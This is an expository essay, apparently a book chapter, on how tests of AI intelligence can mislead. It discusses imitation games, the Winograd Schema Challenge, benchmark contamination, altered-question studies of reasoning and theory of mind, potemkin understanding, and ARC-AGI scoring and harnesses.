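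The link depends on adding scores for two different skills, fooling others and judging. DeepSeek V3.2 was better at fooling others than both Gemini and Claude Opus, and GPT-5.4 came only sixth at judging. Nine models are also too few to show that the pattern will last, and agreement with benchmarks supports the ranking only as far as the benchmarks can be trusted. The game can also produce false negatives. Mitropolsky and colleagues give the example of a system that asks for a password known only to its own copies. Any other system would fail, however capable it was. Letting the imitator question a copy of its target beforehand solves that problem, but it sometimes led the imitator to exaggerate the target's habits, which made detection easier.

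In these games between models, longer tests helped some judges but not others. Claude Opus correctly judged whether it was facing itself or Gemini 40 per cent of the time with one question and 90 per cent of the time with three or more. Ministral did no better with extra questions and was still wrong about Gemini. Human judges seem to vary too. Extra time helped judges identify the LLaMA model in Zhang and colleagues' live game, but it did little for Finnish judges who were listening for slang. Shieber's argument for long tests also requires unpredictable questions, which an hour of small talk wouldn't supply. A longer game reduces false positives for intelligence when the judge spends the time on unfamiliar problems.

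Even then, asking "Which one is human?" rewards a system for hiding abilities that people lack. It would be better for the judge to set both players the same unfamiliar problems, ask follow-up questions about their solutions, and mark the answers against criteria fixed in advance, without trying to guess who is human. Posing as a teenager would then not help a system, ELIZA would score close to zero, and a superhuman answer would earn full marks. The human player's score would still be useful because it would show how hard the problems were. The test would no longer involve imitation, and it would be much closer to the oral examination that Turing used to explain the purpose of his game.

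## Do questions with fixed answers prevent imitation?

When a test has an answer key, a system gains nothing by using slang or dropping apostrophes, but it can still pass by remembering the answers or by using a shortcut (a feature of the question that gives the answer away). Computer scientists learned this from a test they had designed to replace Turing's. Language models' scores on it rose from chance level to near-human in about three years, but the test's designers concluded that the models still lacked the ability it was supposed to detect.

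### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, and described it in full with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

The system has to say what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. People work this out from what they know about objects and containers, usually without noticing that the pronoun is ambiguous. Levesque expected a machine to need the same knowledge. He named the challenge after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a similar pair about councillors and demonstrators.

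*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains two rules meant to keep out shortcuts. First, the meanings of single words must not settle the answer. A pair of sentences in which women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic breaks this rule, since pills can't be pregnant. Second, a statistical association must not give the answer. A sentence in which a racing car zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast breaks this rule, since "racing car" and "fast" often appear together in text.

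The pairs guard against cruder tricks. A system that always picks the first noun gets one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong. The designers planned to draw one sentence at random from each pair, so this system would score 50 per cent on average, the same as guessing. In *Back to Square One* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed a stricter rule that gives credit only for getting both sentences in a pair right, so the same system would score zero.

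| System | Single sentences right | Both twins right |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first noun | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Knows 80% of the pairs, picks the first noun in the rest | 90% | 80% |

Marking the twins together greatly lowers the score of a system that answers by a fixed habit, but it lowers a high score much less. A system that gets 90 per cent of the sentences right must get at least 80 per cent of the pairs right, because each mistake can spoil only one pair.

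### From guessing to 90 per cent

The challenge ran as a contest only once, in 2016, with six entries. Good pairs of pronoun problems were hard to write, and Davis managed only about three pairs an hour. The organisers therefore tested the entries on 60 unpaired problems, which came mostly from published books. The best entry scored 58 per cent. Most of the other entries relied on hand-coded knowledge that covered only the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones.

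Language models allowed a different method, in which a program replaces "it" with "the trophy", then with "the suitcase", and uses the model to calculate which version of the sentence is more probable. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first better-than-chance score on the original collection was 57.1 per cent, in 2018. Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5 per cent in May 2019. By November, another team had reached 90.1 per cent by further training a model called RoBERTa on a new collection of about 44,000 similar problems. People score around 95 per cent.

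Some of the sentences break the rule about associations. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and "it" has to be repaired or removed. People write about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees. One group of researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273 in the standard set. A system that solved only those and guessed at the rest would score about 57 per cent on average, so these sentences could explain roughly what the first system to beat chance scored, but not a score of 90 per cent.

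### Why the designers were not convinced

Elazar and colleagues gave three reasons for doubting the high scores: lenient marking, leftover shortcuts, and knowledge that had leaked from the training data. When they corrected for these, existing models scored considerably lower.

Kocijan and colleagues think the deeper mistake was to assume that a machine must do a task the way people do it. People use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, so the designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge took success with pronouns as a sign of common sense. But RoBERTa could fill in missing words and, with extra training, work out what pronouns referred to, even though it couldn't hold a conversation or carry out a new task from instructions. Anyone who had accepted the challenge as a substitute for Turing's test would have had to call RoBERTa intelligent.

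Several people had predicted this. Ed Hovy, a specialist in language processing, told Morgenstern in 2011 that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge with the right resources. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

The test was also narrow. Its sentences touched on physical objects and everyday social life, but only one involved one person's beliefs about another's beliefs, and hardly any involved crafts or farming. So even a version that models couldn't solve using shortcuts would have shown competence only in the subjects it covered.

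Later models can solve such sentences without special training on them, and Kocijan and colleagues accept that the criticisms by Elazar's group don't apply to those models. A general-purpose model's success is harder to dismiss as a trick learned for the test. But it is still success at one small task, and the model's other abilities are better evidence of its common sense. Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any large collection of short questions of a single kind could be enough. They suggest longer tasks with free-form answers, or interactive questioning, and admit that these are much harder to mark. Free-form answers would also again require a human judge, or a program to replace one.

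### Contamination and its checks

Davis and his colleagues had the Winograd sentences on the web from the start, so any model trained on a large sample of the web may have had them in its training data. Six items in a popular training set for pronoun problems were also very similar to some of the 273 test sentences. Davis wrote another 60 pairs in 2015 and kept them unpublished.

Researchers have several ways of looking for contamination, and each one misses some cases:

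- They can search the training data for strings of words that also occur in the test. Usually only the developer has the data, and a paraphrase or translation of a question will escape the search.
- They can give the model the beginning of a test item and see whether it completes the exact wording. If it does, it has almost certainly seen the item. If it doesn't, it may still remember the answer.
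- They can compare scores on items published before and after the model's training data ends. A lower score on the later items may only mean that they are harder.
- They can write a new set of questions in the same style. Researchers at Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading models did almost as well as before.

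Near copies of test questions are the hardest to deal with. In Communications of the ACM's *Beyond Turing*, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, said GPT-4 had probably passed the bar exam because it had seen enough similar questions. He offered this as an opinion and did not test it. Human candidates also prepare with past papers, and this isn't considered cheating. A model that learned to answer legal questions from past papers has the ability a licensing body wants to test. But its pass is much weaker evidence that it could cope with an unfamiliar field.

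Contamination is especially misleading when the answer key is faulty, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a real bug report from an open-source software project and automatically tests the model's repair. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4 per cent), or about one in six of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability. It also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of the same kind, in 2026, and the two audits between them found both leaked problems and tests that reject correct solutions.

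Suppose a bug has four equally good fixes, and the test accepts only the one the project's programmers chose. A capable programmer who picks one at random will pass a quarter of the time, while a model that remembers the published fix will pass every time. The same flaw therefore produces both false negatives and false positives. On a test with such items, a near-perfect score should worry a tester more than a slightly lower one.

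### Changing the question

Pfungst's experiments with Clever Hans suggest a more active check. He kept the sums the same and changed only things that wouldn't matter to a horse that could add, such as whether blinkers blocked Hans's view of the questioner.

A tester can treat a language model in the same way, by changing something that shouldn't affect anyone with the ability and checking whether the score falls. Removing something the ability needs also helps. If a system still picks the right noun after the tester deletes the words about fitting into a suitcase, it isn't reasoning about suitcases.

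In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues altered 11 tasks, each time changing an assumption that people usually leave unstated. In ordinary base ten, 27 plus 62 is 89. In base nine, which has no digit 9, the same sum is 100, which stands for eighty-one. Another task swapped the starting squares of the bishops and knights in chess. Someone who has learned the general procedure should be able to adapt it. GPT-4 and the other models got a fair number of the altered items right, but they did consistently worse than on the familiar ones. The researchers also used simple questions to check that the models had understood the new rule, since a model could get a sum wrong because it ignored the words "in base nine" and not because it was bad at arithmetic.

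For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and had a program fill in new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, though GPT-4o's average hardly changed. Small differences mean little, because a model that gets 95 per cent of such problems right in the long run will usually score between about 91 and 99 on a particular set of 100.

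Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones. On problems like this, the worst-affected model's score fell by about 65 percentage points. The score of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early "reasoning model" (one trained to write out a long chain of steps before answering), fell by 17.5 points.

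These results describe models from 2023 and 2024. Later reasoning models write and check much longer chains of steps, and the best of them could probably add two-digit numbers in base nine or ignore an irrelevant detail about undersized kiwis in a word problem. The drops in accuracy were good evidence about the models that Wu's and Mirzadeh's teams tested, but they did not show a permanent limit on what language models can do.

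### Stories about false beliefs

Researchers have tried one set of altered questions on several generations of models. The questions test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-olds on two standard tests of this ability. In the first, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. In the second, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. When John comes back, he should look in the basket.

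Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed small details of a test to reverse the right answer. In the original test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", can't see inside, and believes the label. When the bag was transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95 per cent probability to "chocolate" as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". It made the same mistake when Sam couldn't read the label and when she had filled the bag herself.

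Ullman's stories are now public, so newer models may have learned the answers. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) therefore tests seven of his changes with two new stories each. A right answer with sound reasoning earned full marks, and a near miss or a mistake the model corrected when asked why earned half. The last column below averages the marks of four reasoning models: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini.

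| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's probability for the wrong answer | Reasoning models' average mark |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 94% |
| Sam can't read | 98% | 81% |
| A trusted friend has told Sam what is inside | 97% | 94% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 87% | 88% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 13% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0% |
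| Mark has told John that he will move the cat | 97% | 100% |

The reasoning models passed most of the changes that GPT-3.5 had failed. Claude scored 71 per cent when it reasoned first and 50 per cent when it answered directly. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already find, and doubt that it gives them a new kind of social reasoning. These figures are rough because the test used only 14 stories.

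The two remaining failures are almost total. In one new story, someone moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase, where anyone entering the room would see it. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" in its summary of its reasoning, and answered that the owner would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. A learned habit would explain the answer equally well, because the story closely resembles one that psychologists have retold for decades.

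Models' mistakes on Ullman's transparent-bag story may have little to do with beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the story a little at a time to find out where models went wrong. They concluded that models often failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), stating such implications outright removes many of the errors on Ullman's stories. A model that needs this help lacks some common sense about seeing, but it may still be able to reason about what follows from a belief.

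Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a good average. If a machine gets a hundred multiplications like 5 × 5 right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised its tables, and nobody would say it has mastered 99 per cent of multiplication. This is the right way to judge a claim that a system has learned a general method, but only if the failure is systematic. Ullman had to correct an early draft that reported an additional failure on the transparent-bag story, because an accidental double space in the question had caused the wrong answer. With a single space, the model preferred "popcorn" by 58 per cent to 36. A failure that depends on an extra space shows that the model is unreliable, but it is poor evidence about what the model has learned.

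Kosinski's revised study, published in 2024, counted control stories toward the score. Each of his 40 tasks contained a false-belief story, three versions in which the character knows the truth, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to pass, which someone tossing a coin would do once in 256 attempts. A model that always predicted a false belief would score zero, just as one that always picks the first noun does with Winograd twins. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds.

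### Potemkin understanding

Definitions are also easy to mark and easy to learn from text. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could use the concepts they defined. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then agrees that the word doesn't rhyme.

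Exams work for people, the paper argues, because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. Let an interpretation of a concept be a function *f* that marks every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and let *f\** be the correct one. The paper defines a *keystone* as a smallest set of examples such that any human whose *f* agrees with *f\** on the whole set also agrees with it everywhere else. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f\** on the keystone but differs from it somewhere else. Human exams are therefore valid for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people, and may fail if they don't. "Understanding" here means the ability to apply a concept correctly, so the argument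 doesn't depend on Searle's.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and judged 94.2 per cent of the definitions correct. They then gave each model tasks on the concepts it had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Reported failure rate | Answers actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Is this pair of words a slant rhyme? | 0.55 | About 27.5% |
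| Generate | Invent a game in which one player has a dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete this poem so that it is a haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

The classification figure is double the share of wrong answers, because random guessing would get half of those questions wrong and the researchers wanted a score of 1 to mean chance performance. They didn't double the other two figures.

They also asked nine models to produce an example or a non-example of each concept, and later to say which it was. The models contradicted themselves about 11 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did so 32 per cent of the time, but the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so only about 2 per cent of the time. In another experiment, the models wrote and answered new questions related to ones they had already got right, then marked their own answers. Their marks were wrong about 31 per cent of the time. They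 treat this figure as a lower limit on misunderstanding, since a model might also approve its own mistakes. But the figure could also include errors by models that understood the concept and misapplied the marking instructions.

The main weakness is the lack of a human comparison. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't prove understanding in people either. Its writer also objects that doubling the figures makes the results look worse, but then halves all three columns when only the first needed it. The writer still guesses that people would fail less often than the models did. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to the worry about difficulty with examples of mistakes that no competent person would make. Because they chose the examples for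 that purpose, these can't show how often people would fail the other tasks.

Some of the tasks do look hard. In one, the model has to construct a three-by-three table of payoffs with a given number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse) and no number used twice. An economist could easily get this wrong without pencil and paper. For the psychological biases, the models had to decide whether Reddit posts showed biases such as naive cynicism, and the correct answer was the majority view of three hired psychologists. DeepSeek-R1 got about 41 per cent of those classifications wrong, but only 9 per cent of the classifications in game theory, where the answer can be calculated. At least some of the reported failures may be disagreements with the psychologists about how to interpret a post.

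The framework is also stricter than any exam. Under its literal definition, a poet who miscounts one syllable would have potemkin understanding, because the poet's *f* differs from *f\**.

Even so, a 40 per cent failure rate after a correct definition is a large gap, and later work has found a similar one. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) reports that models can often describe a newly coined Chinese word but fail to restore the expression it came from. It attributes this to training data that seldom spells out the connection and to the fact that nobody trains models to make it. Human text contains many definitions, so by the mimicry argument a correct definition is weak evidence of any further ability. Testers who want to know whether a model can use a concept should give it new cases rather than ask for a definition.

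### What a lower score shows

Suppose a model's score falls from 95 to 60 per cent when a tester alters the questions. Some of the original right answers must have depended on whatever the tester changed. The fall doesn't prove that the model was only imitating, because a system with nothing but stored answers should have scored far below 60 per cent. It also doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, because the altered questions may be harder. The best way to check whether they are is to give both versions to people. If people's scores fall from 97 to 85 per cent, difficulty may explain roughly 12 of the model's 35 lost points, and the other 23 need a different explanation.

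Few of the studies described here did this. Ullman gave no human scores for his altered stories, relying instead on research showing that young children grasp the principles behind the changes. The missing scores matter for the story in which the cat sits on top of the box, because it ends by saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, and some readers might take that as a hint that he hasn't noticed the cat.

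People are less consistent when a problem is altered than critics of language models tend to assume. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble asked primary school pupils how old a ship's captain was if the ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats. Of 97 pupils, 76 calculated an answer from those numbers. Adults have similar trouble with the psychologist Peter Wason's card puzzle, which asks which cards to turn over to check a rule of the form "if P, then Q". In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox gave it to American students. Nearly three quarters solved a version about under-age drinking, but none solved the version with letters and numbers, although the logic is identical. By Ullman's standard, those students had no general grasp of "if". A kinder reading is that their ability worked best on familiar material, and the same may be true of a model that adds well in base ten and badly in base nine.

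A score that doesn't fall is also ambiguous. It rules out dependence on the feature the tester changed, but the system may depend on another. Published alterations can also end up in training data, so later models may already have seen them. Testers can slow this down by writing new ones for each model and keeping them private, as Davis did with his last 60 pairs. But every altered question still resembles a familiar one, and a model that has practised on thousands of variations may answer the next one correctly without being able to solve a new kind of problem.

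## Can novel problems separate reasoning from recall?

A new kind of problem can separate reasoning from recall, but only while it stays new. The best-known examples are the ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) puzzles, which François Chollet designed to be easy for people without practice. AI systems have now reached high scores on all three versions. Practice on similar puzzles probably explains part of the rise, at least on the first two.

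### Buying skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to judging machines by their skill at chosen tasks, because a developer with enough training data or hand-written knowledge can produce almost any level of skill. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. A chess program's skill, however, may show only that its programmers are intelligent, as Block held about his lookup machine.

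Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up better at them. In simplified form, his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

To define the last three terms, he imagined the shortest computer program that does a task well enough. The program's length stands for how much there is to know about the task.

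- *Skill* is the level of performance the tester requires. *Value* is a weight for how much the tester cares about the task.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the program that someone would still have to work out, given the system's starting knowledge and the simplest rule that fits all the practice examples. If that simple rule also works in the test, the difficulty is zero.
- *Priors* are the share of the program that the system already contains before it practises.
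- *Experience* is the useful information that practice supplies, measured on the same scale. It counts only what is new to the system, so if a slow learner needs to see the same thing six times, all six count.

The full formula also averages over the possible courses of training, so a system that reaches the required skill only some of the time scores lower.

Suppose three systems play a game equally well, and the shortest program for playing it that well is 1,000 bits long. Two of them start with 200 of those bits, can get another 300 from practice, and have to work out the remaining 500 themselves. One of these two learns from a single round of practice, and the other needs six. The third system is a lookup machine that contained everything from the start.

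| | Quick learner | Slow learner | Lookup machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 |

A test of skill would give the quick learner, the slow learner and the lookup machine the same mark. Chollet's formula gives the quick learner a score four times as high as the slow learner's, and gives the lookup machine zero.

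Nobody can apply the formula exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a task. Chollet offered it as a guide to designing tests. In practice, he recommended comparing systems that have similar prior knowledge and can reach the same level of skill, to see which needs less experience to reach it.

The definition is also narrower than the ordinary idea of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue replying to Chollet, doubts that intelligence is just efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. A slow learner that eventually did well at every kind of task would have general intelligence in the sense of broad ability. Efficiency matters to a tester mainly because unfamiliar tasks allow little practice, so a system that needs a lot of practice will fail many of them.

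### From puzzles to games

An ARC puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver then gets another starting grid and has to draw the result, choosing the right size and getting every cell correct. In one puzzle, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. In another, the solver has to pick out the shape that appears most often.

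The puzzles use no words or facts about the world. They rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects hold together, counting up to about ten, and simple geometry. Chollet created most of them without a program, because anyone who worked out how such a program operated could solve every puzzle it made. He published 800 puzzles and kept 200 private so that neither a system nor its developer could prepare for those 200.

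He also acknowledged that he had no evidence that a high score would predict success at anything else, and that there might be ways to solve the puzzles without intelligence. In the first public contest, in 2020, the winner solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of ready-made operations.

In 2024, Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how they have changed. The 2019 puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but needs longer chains of reasoning. People spend about five minutes on each of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for the originals.

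ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to work out both to win a series of increasingly difficult levels. There are 25 public games for demonstration. Another 55 are "semi-private", for testing models that run on their developers' computers, and 55 more are reserved for the foundation's competition. The designers made the hidden games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

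### Counting the moves

ARC-AGI-3's score depends on how many moves a player makes. For each level, the scorer divides the number of moves people needed by the number the system needed, and squares the result. If people needed 10 moves, a system that takes 20 gets 25 per cent for that level, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Using fewer moves than people did earns a small bonus, up to a limit.

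Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth five fifteenths. A system that completes three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 40 per cent, while one that completes all five but takes twice as many moves as people on each scores only 25 per cent. Testers also stop a model once it has used five times as many moves on a level as a typical person. A system that would have solved every game slowly can therefore get a low score, which would be a false negative for anyone who cares about ability rather than speed of learning.

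Moves are a reasonable measure of experience within a game, and counting them stops a system from winning by trying everything. But the count leaves out the reasoning between moves and all the training before the game, so it captures only part of the denominator in Chollet's formula. Two models with the same score may have had very different amounts of practice at similar games.

The designers gave each game to ten members of the public and kept only games that at least two of them completed. When the foundation reports that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it therefore means that some people solved each one, and a typical person may not be able to solve them all. The number of moves to beat is based only on people who finished the level.

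### How the scores rose

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow until systems began to do more computation on each puzzle during the test. In the 2024 competition, the best entry reached about 54 per cent, partly by adjusting its model to each puzzle using that puzzle's examples. That December, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 88 per cent on another hidden set at its most expensive setting.

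ARC-AGI-2 stayed hard for language models for only a little over a year. The best models scored about 3 per cent in May 2025 and 92.5 per cent in July 2026.

Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3. At its release, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent on the semi-private games. Two later models did no better, scoring 0.43 and 0.18 per cent in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 reached about 30 per cent in July. In September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another.

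### One model, two scores

The two set-ups differ in their harness, the software that controls things such as a model's tools and memory during a test. ARC Prize originally meant to report official scores without any special harness. It argued that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need outside help with each new task, and that scores achieved with a harness built for these games would partly measure the intelligence of whoever built it. In an early trial, one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game, but left it at 0 on another.

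OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected instead to the official software, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the software deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, rather than deleting the oldest part of the record, used "compaction", in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. With both changes, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

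ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. Its Standard harness lets every model carry forward the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra are retained private reasoning and compaction. The table shows some of Astra's scores at different levels of "reasoning effort", a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
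|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, it also scored higher with no effort than with low effort. This may be because a model that reasons less in private writes more of its reasoning in its notes, which the harness keeps.

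The adapter's score is the better evidence of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. The people who set the human baseline kept their train of thought between moves, and ARC Prize says the adapter preserves the model's own thinking too, without giving it hints about the games. A system that fails in the Standard harness may be able to learn the game but be bad at leaving itself notes, in which case the failure would be a false negative. ARC Prize replies that a future generally intelligent system should manage under the Standard conditions too. That may be true, but note-taking is only one ability among many, and people who are poor at it can still learn games.

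The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7, so a change of harness can't explain that difference. It probably can't explain all of Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter either, because Sol reached only 38.3 per cent with similar memory features, and on the easier public games.

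A harness that adds new tools also makes it unfair to compare a model's score with that of people playing unaided. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, but that result is self-reported. In another set-up that ARC Prize tried, Astra could write and run code, and it built small programs to solve mazes and predict the movements of guards. The human testers had no such tools, so the result describes Astra with a computer, though that may be how people will use it.

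Researchers also disagree about what the low early scores measured. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that success on ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception rather than planning. A model usually receives each picture as thousands of numbers, which could make shapes hard to recognise. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper counters that Claude Opus 4.6 received its pictures in the same form when the right harness raised its score on one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent. Perception was therefore not an absolute barrier in that game, but the model may still have needed the harness to help it interpret the pictures.

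### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it general intelligence

In the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had predicted that AI systems would still need far more exploration than people even after they could finish the games, and it acknowledges that this was wrong for the best models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the model with which general intelligence arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

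ARC Prize did not agree, though it called the result a major milestone. It had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. Unlike most of life, the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. Chollet's original doubt also remains, because nobody has shown that a high score predicts success in other fields. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise argues that the whole series may measure skill at one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

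Astra was also efficient only in the number of moves it made. Its best run on the 55 semi-private games cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Ranking the same systems by money or electricity would give quite a different order from ranking them by moves.

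ARC Prize has good reasons for caution, but it says the series is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and people. It looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current models, and replaces them once models succeed. A series built this way can show that a system still lacks something, but not that it lacks nothing, because the designers can always look for another gap.

### Right answers from unintended rules

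An exact grid is hard to produce by luck, but a solver can produce it using a rule the designer didn't intend. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced easier puzzles for studying this. They cover sixteen basic ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", and each idea appears in several puzzles.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), from Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, compares three reasoning models with people on grid puzzles. The researchers asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for both the finished grid and the rule behind it. They then sorted the rules into three classes: the intended rule, an unintended rule that still fits the examples, and a rule that doesn't fit them.

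In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, and a person gave that as the rule. Claude's rule was to find the rarest colours, put their code numbers in order and take the second smallest. This fitted the examples and gave the right answer. But the code numbers are arbitrary labels that stand for colours when the puzzle is written as text, so Claude's rule could fail if someone numbered the colours differently.

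When the models received the puzzles as text and could use a programming tool, o3 got about 76 per cent of the grids right, slightly more than people's 73 per cent. About 27 per cent of o3's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did about the same share of Gemini's, 19 per cent of Claude's and 7 per cent of people's. The models' rules also mentioned cells, rows and numbers much more often than people's rules, which more often mentioned shapes and objects.

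These figures support the group's main point, that accuracy alone can overstate the ability a puzzle was meant to test. The contrast with people is less certain. The researchers couldn't classify about 19 per cent of the rules that went with people's right answers. If all of these were unintended, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. People also saw the puzzles as pictures, so code numbers couldn't mislead them.

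A model might not have used the rule it stated, but the researchers found that the grid matched the stated rule in more than 90 per cent of the cases they examined. However, when each model tried 48 of the puzzles three times, its rules fell into the same class all three times for only a little over half of those 48. The study is therefore better evidence of how often these models used unintended rules than of how any of them solves a particular puzzle.

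Grid accuracy alone can also understate an ability. When o3 saw the puzzles as pictures, it got 29 per cent of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles. In some puzzles, it found the rule but failed to produce the correct grid.

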